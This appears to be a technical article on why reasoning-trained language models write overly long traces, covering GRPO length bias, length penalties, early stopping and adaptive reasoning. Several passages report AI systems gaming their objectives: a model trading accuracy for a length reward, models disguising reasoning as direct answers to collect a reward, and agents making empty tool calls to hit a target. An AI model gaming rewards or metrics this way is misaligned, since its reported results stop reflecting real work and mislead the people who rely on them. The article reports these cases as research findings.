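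Reinforcement learning builds on habits that the base model already has. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Its replies already included remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflects more often, but they found that responses containing these reflections weren't necessarily more accurate.

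### The length bias in GRPO

The training algorithm can also lengthen traces by accident. The original version of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so every token gets this weight:

weight per token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the rollout

Liu and colleagues worked out what this does to wrong answers. Take two wrong answers, both with an advantage of −1:

| Wrong answer | GRPO | With a constant divisor of 4,000 |
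|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | −1 ÷ 200 = −0.005 | −1 ÷ 4,000 = −0.00025 |
| 2,000 tokens | −1 ÷ 2,000 = −0.0005 | −1 ÷ 4,000 = −0.00025 |

GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another and the weights add up to −1 for both, each token of the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. But the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an update that treats both answers equally must give all their tokens the same weight. Dividing by length therefore punishes the long answer a tenth as severely, and when the model can't solve a problem, training favours long failures over short ones.

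The bias reverses for correct answers. With an advantage of +1, each token gets +0.005 in the short answer and +0.0005 in the long one, so training favours short correct answers.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts get right.

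When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO, its answers grew longer under both as rewards rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing even when rewards were improving more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. Because answers grew under both versions, the bias isn't the only cause of long traces. The experiment also removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the division by length.

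Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of correct and incorrect answers roughly cancel out in GRPO, and that the bias does more harm in GSPO, a variant that uses the probabilities of whole answers. Some cancellation is likely because the advantages in each GRPO group add up to zero. But *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on correct and incorrect answers together produced longer answers than training on correct ones alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) links longer answers to harder training sets, which yield more incorrect answers.

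Developers can check for the bias by plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. If the wrong answers keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat, the division by length may be the cause. Switching algorithms may not remove the bias, because Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method.

### After the first correct answer

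A model can reach the right answer, keep reasoning and end with a wrong one. To measure this, *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cuts each reasoning trace at every line break and forces the model to answer from the text so far. The paper calls reasoning after the first correct answer verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. The table compares full traces with an ideal rule that stops at the first correct answer.

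| Model and test | No reasoning (%) | Full trace (%) | Ideal stop (%) | Steps, full → ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 126 → 29 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 373 → 30 |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 177 → 31 |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 514 → 145 |

Qwen3's 33-point gap on AIME is the share of attempts that reached a correct answer but did not end with it. Nobody could gain those points in practice, because the ideal rule for when to stop reasoning requires the answer key.

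Lucky guesses also account for part of the gap. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that switches between all four will give the right one at some point without having solved the problem. Luck explains less of the gap on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999. In tests with images, harmful overthinking was also more common on open questions than on multiple-choice ones (24% versus 11% of the cases where the model found the answer). A stricter test would count an answer as found only if the model gave it several times in a row.

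Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 harmful traces from the image tests. The models more often misread the picture or changed their answer without good reason than miscalculated. Calculation errors were never the most common type for any model on any benchmark. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

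Models also differ in how they reason for too long. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split reasoning traces into steps that each contain an answer, and to label how each step relates to earlier ones. Qwen3-235B fits a pattern they call Explorer, in which the model tries many answers and may reach the right one at any stage. Qwen3-32B and most of the others fit Late Landing, in which the model approaches the right answer gradually and then keeps verifying it.

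On level-3 date problems, Qwen3-235B (the Explorer) got 63% right when it had to answer after eight steps, but overthinking lowered this to 53% when its reasoning had no limit. Qwen3-32B (the Late Landing model) got 85% right with the eight-step limit and 84% without it, so overthinking mostly wasted time.

### A different definition for coding agents

Evidence from early 2025 seems to show that more reasoning reduces overthinking. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, report that OpenAI's o1 scored 35% higher on overthinking at low reasoning effort than at high effort. (The averages they list, 2.77 and 2.43 on a ten-point scale, differ by only 14%.)

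The study defines overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of interacting with the environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge, gave high overthinking scores to coding agents that planned without acting, issued several dependent commands without waiting for the results, or stopped without testing their work. But an agent can issue rash commands or give up early after very little reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so Claude could judge only its visible behaviour. The result suggests that agents may act less carefully when they reason less, but the study didn't measure whether any reasoning tokens were unnecessary.

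Changing how the agent issued commands made a bigger difference. When o1 at high effort used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and the share of software issues it resolved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%.

### Charging for length

The most direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward for every token, but a crude charge can ruin a model. In a test from *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, its average answer on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Applying the reward formula to these results gives

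before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

after: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

The average reward rose by 42% while the model got worse at mathematics. The penalty for using 200 tokens was as large as the reward for a correct answer, so the model learned to use fewer tokens even though this made it less accurate.

As with tool calls, penalizing length only in correct answers is safer. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which this made training more stable. Even then, GRPO can magnify small differences in length when all the rollouts are correct. Dr. GRPO avoids this because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

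The charge can also depend on difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) charges only for tokens close to the maximum length, and multiplies the charge for correct rollouts by

(share of rollouts that solve the problem)^γ

With γ = 1, the penalty for a correct rollout is nine times as large on a problem the model solves 90% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time. Rollouts that hit the maximum length without finishing always receive the full penalty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) goes further by training the model to write less on easy problems and more on hard ones, and reports higher accuracy than with ordinary GRPO.

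How the penalty is spread over a reasoning trace also matters. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every reasoning step badly hurt accuracy on AIME. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4%. The paper's own method, which divides the penalty unevenly, matched that accuracy with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

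*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) compares several ways of controlling length:

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, fixed budget | 10.1 | 3,954 | 75.2 | 3,868 |
| L1, trained to hit a set length | 22.5 | 3,895 | 83.3 | 3,669 |
| ThinkPrune, trained under a token limit | 36.5 | 6,624 | 86.5 | 2,219 |
| DPO | 25.4 | 9,757 | 79.4 | 3,123 |
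| Length reward from Kimi K1.5 | 33.1 | 5,013 | 86.8 | 1,762 |
| Adaptive switching, shorter setting | 39.7 | 5,894 | 85.1 | 1,463 |
| Adaptive switching, longer setting | 43.3 | 7,148 | 87.3 | 1,613 |

S1 and L1 used nearly 4,000 tokens on both hard problems (AIME) and easier ones (MATH). The other methods used about three to four times as many tokens on AIME as on MATH, and all of them did better on AIME than S1 and L1. The methods also differ in ways other than length control, but the pattern is a good reason not to impose one length on every problem.

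These studies mostly measure accuracy and length, so we can only infer how their methods affect readability. A per-token penalty applies equally to a useless recheck and to a sentence that explains the next step, so it may make traces cryptic as well as short.

### Training on short traces

Developers can also fine-tune a model on traces that are already short. Yue and colleagues describe methods that estimate each token's importance, delete the least important tokens and train on the rest. This could remove the words that connect the calculations while keeping the calculations themselves, so the model may learn to write in a kind of shorthand. S-GRPO, another method in their survey, interrupts one trace at several points and rewards correct answers more the earlier they come. It doesn't edit the wording, so the resulting traces should be easier to read.

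Preference tuning can teach a model to reason more briefly by favouring the shorter of two correct traces. In the comparison above, however, DPO produced the longest traces on AIME and was much less accurate there than the length reward.

Training on short examples may do little for problems that are beyond the model. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied puzzles in which a model has to track an arrangement through many moves. Fine-tuning on traces of the optimal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

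### Choosing between reasoning and a direct answer

Some models can learn to skip the trace when they don't need it. *AdaptThink* (2025) trains a model with a score that, in simplified form, is

score = 1 if correct + δ if the model answers directly − original model's accuracy on the question

If δ is 0.05, training favours direct answers on questions where skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. The software makes the model use both modes during training, so a model that always reasons at first can still learn when to answer directly.

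AdaptThink cut the average response length by 53.0% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 40.1% for one with 7 billion. Accuracy rose by 2.4 and 2.3 points, respectively. The models still reasoned more often on AIME than on easier tests, which preserves reasoning on hard problems better than a fixed limit does. The remaining reasoning traces are ordinary, but direct answers include no reasoning for a user to check.

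Caldarella and colleagues' results also favour this approach. DualMind-VLM, an image model trained to choose between modes, averaged 11.2 steps, compared with 23.4 for VL-Rethinker, a model trained to think more. Their accuracy was almost the same (66.3% and 66.6%), and harmful overthinking was less common in DualMind-VLM (8.6% against 11.1%). The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing between modes.

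### Stopping early or lowering the effort

Software can also interrupt a finished model. Zhang and colleagues tried stopping after two self-checks in a row that confirmed the same answer. On the level-3 date problems, this roughly halved the output of both Qwen3 models, but the effect on accuracy was very different:

| Model and rule | Accuracy (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no rule | 52.9 | 2,722 |
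| Qwen3-235B, stop after two checks | 62.2 | 1,315 |
| Qwen3-32B, no rule | 83.8 | 4,000 |
| Qwen3-32B, stop after two checks | 68.9 | 1,874 |
| Qwen3-32B, stop after three checks | 80.2 | 2,463 |

A rule that suits an Explorer can therefore damage a Late Landing model. Zhang and colleagues tuned and tested the rules on the same problems, so results on new problems may be worse. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the checks, and a product would need something cheaper.

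Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. The average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but this rise is inconsistent with the accuracy figures. Accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of traces that contained a correct answer at some point. That share would have risen from 76.6% to 82.7%, but cutting a trace short can't add a correct answer to it. The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence against this stopping rule than the reported rise in harmful overthinking.

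NoWait, a method that Yue and colleagues describe, prevents the model from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively". This removes useful second thoughts along with useless ones. Early stopping doesn't change what the model has already written, but the trace may end before the model has explained why it chose its answer.

A lower effort setting is easier to apply but weakens performance on hard tasks. In Cuadron and colleagues' tests, o1 resolved 29.1% of software issues at high effort for $1,400 and 21.0% at low effort for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score gave 27.3% for $800, and three attempts gave 30.3% for $1,200. These prices are now out of date, but it can still be worth testing several cheap attempts against one expensive one. Lowering the effort does little for readability if the provider hides the reasoning trace,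 and if the trace is visible, it leaves less of the working to check.

### Reusing reasoning skills

Models often work out the same method repeatedly. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, had a model turn earlier solutions into short cards that describe when to use a technique, what to do and what to avoid. For a new problem, the software finds the most relevant cards and adds them to the prompt. The table shows results with and without the cards.

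| Model | Mathematics (%) | Tokens | Programming (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed | 95.1 → 94.9 | 3,453 → 1,411 | 63.6 → 64.4 | 7,500 → 6,730 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 → 93.7 | 1,257 → 976 | 54.2 → 58.3 | 5,080 → 5,177 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 → 61.4 | 819 → 650 | 22.0 → 24.4 | 726 → 480 |

The cards lengthen the prompt, so the savings in cost were smaller than the savings in tokens. The cost of running Doubao on mathematics fell by 53.8%, but the cost of running GPT-OSS-120B on programming rose by 4.8%.

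The method depends on a large, relevant library. On a sample of 500 mathematics questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.6% without cards, 85.2% with a library of 2,500 cards and 91.2% with 93,000. When Zhao and colleagues used cards from a separate collection of contest problems, costs fell in 20 of 25 combinations of model and contest, but accuracy rose in only 13.

On hard problems, where GPT-OSS-120B normally used more than 10,000 tokens, Zhao and colleagues found that the cards worked better than prompts asking for brevity. Prompts that set a token budget or asked for very short drafts reduced the model's accuracy, while the cards raised accuracy on the hardest problems from about 45% to about 80%.

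Some of that rise is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers picked these problems for their unusually long normal runs. The same effect should have helped the two brevity prompts, so their losses are more convincing.

The cards are in ordinary language and may make a trace easier to follow if the reader can see them too. Otherwise, a trace that applies a trick from a card could seem to skip a step.

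### Which method to try

A developer who trains a model with GRPO can first remove the division by response length, since this made wrong answers shorter without hurting accuracy. If traces are still too long, the developer can add a small length penalty on correct answers that is weaker for hard problems, or train the model to choose between reasoning and answering directly. Developers who can't retrain could test a stopping rule on each model separately. For those who only have access to a hosted model, a skill library makes sense if similar problems recur. Otherwise, the cheapest option is to run the model at low effort and retry at high effort when the answer fails a check. If people have to read the traces, some of them should test whether they can follow the shortened versions before release.

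### When reasoning moves into the answer

Shortening or switching off the reasoning trace doesn't always remove the reasoning, which can move into the answer. Many models have a mode in which the software inserts an empty reasoning block and the model goes straight to its answer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B in this mode with GRPO and tested it on 90 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while the average answer grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common. Counting only the tokens in the reasoning block would have given zero throughout, because the block stayed empty.

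To test whether the model was drawing on its reasoning mode, Zhu and colleagues identified the part of its internal state that distinguishes the two modes. They replaced that part with the original model's values as the trained model wrote its answers, and 75% of the improvement disappeared. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, intervened similarly in nine trained versions of three models and removed 42% to 79% of the gain. Equivalent changes in a random direction had almost no effect, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the loss.

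Switching reasoning on was therefore enough to achieve much of the gain. In that mode, the original Qwen3-8B solved 74% of Zhu and colleagues' problems, though it used at least 16,000 tokens per response.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) warns that when a method rewards direct answers, a model can collect the reward by marking its reply as a direct answer and then reasoning inside it. A single token limit doesn't solve the problem, because a limit low enough to catch hidden reasoning on simple questions also flags proper answers to complex ones. AdaptThink's savings are more trustworthy in this respect because they are measured over the whole response.

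Separating the reasoning and direct-answer modes within the network may also help. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the model's direct answers took 180 tokens, compared with 264 after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy stayed at about 87%.

### When reasoning moves into tool calls

Agents can also replace reasoning with tool calls, as GPT-5.6 Luna seems to have done when Sun and colleagues switched its reasoning off. Similarly, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned briefly made frequent calls that often failed, while those that reasoned longer made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. The agents also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than changing the reasoning setting on one model.

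However, reasoning and tool use can increase together. In two of the three training runs in *PRIOR* (2026), reasoning before the first tool call grew during reinforcement learning, from 306 tokens to 391 and from 266 to 385. The paper suggests that training reinforces planning a call because it tends to lead to a correct answer. A length penalty could cut this planning first and leave the agent making poorly chosen calls.

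Prompts can also change how much a model reasons. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that a target such as "make 50+ tool calls" led Claude models to reason less and act more. Given the same prompt, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the target.

Moving work into a tool is sometimes the right choice. On Guo and colleagues' puzzles, twelve models got 17% to 42% right by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with tools. Guo and colleagues explain the failures with a chance of error that grows at every step:

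error at step d = ε₀ + c × d

With ε₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.001, the chance of making no errors is about 78% over 10 steps, 34% over 30 and 10% over 50. These figures closely match the results for GPT-4o, though the researchers fitted the formula to such results. A short program doesn't build up errors in this way, so one tool call to run one can replace thousands of reasoning tokens and give a better answer.

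Tests of methods for shortening reasoning should record the length of the final answer, the number of tool calls and the total charge as well as the length of the reasoning trace, separately for easy and hard tasks. If the trace shrinks by 2,000 tokens and the answer grows by 2,000, the user pays the same and has more to read.
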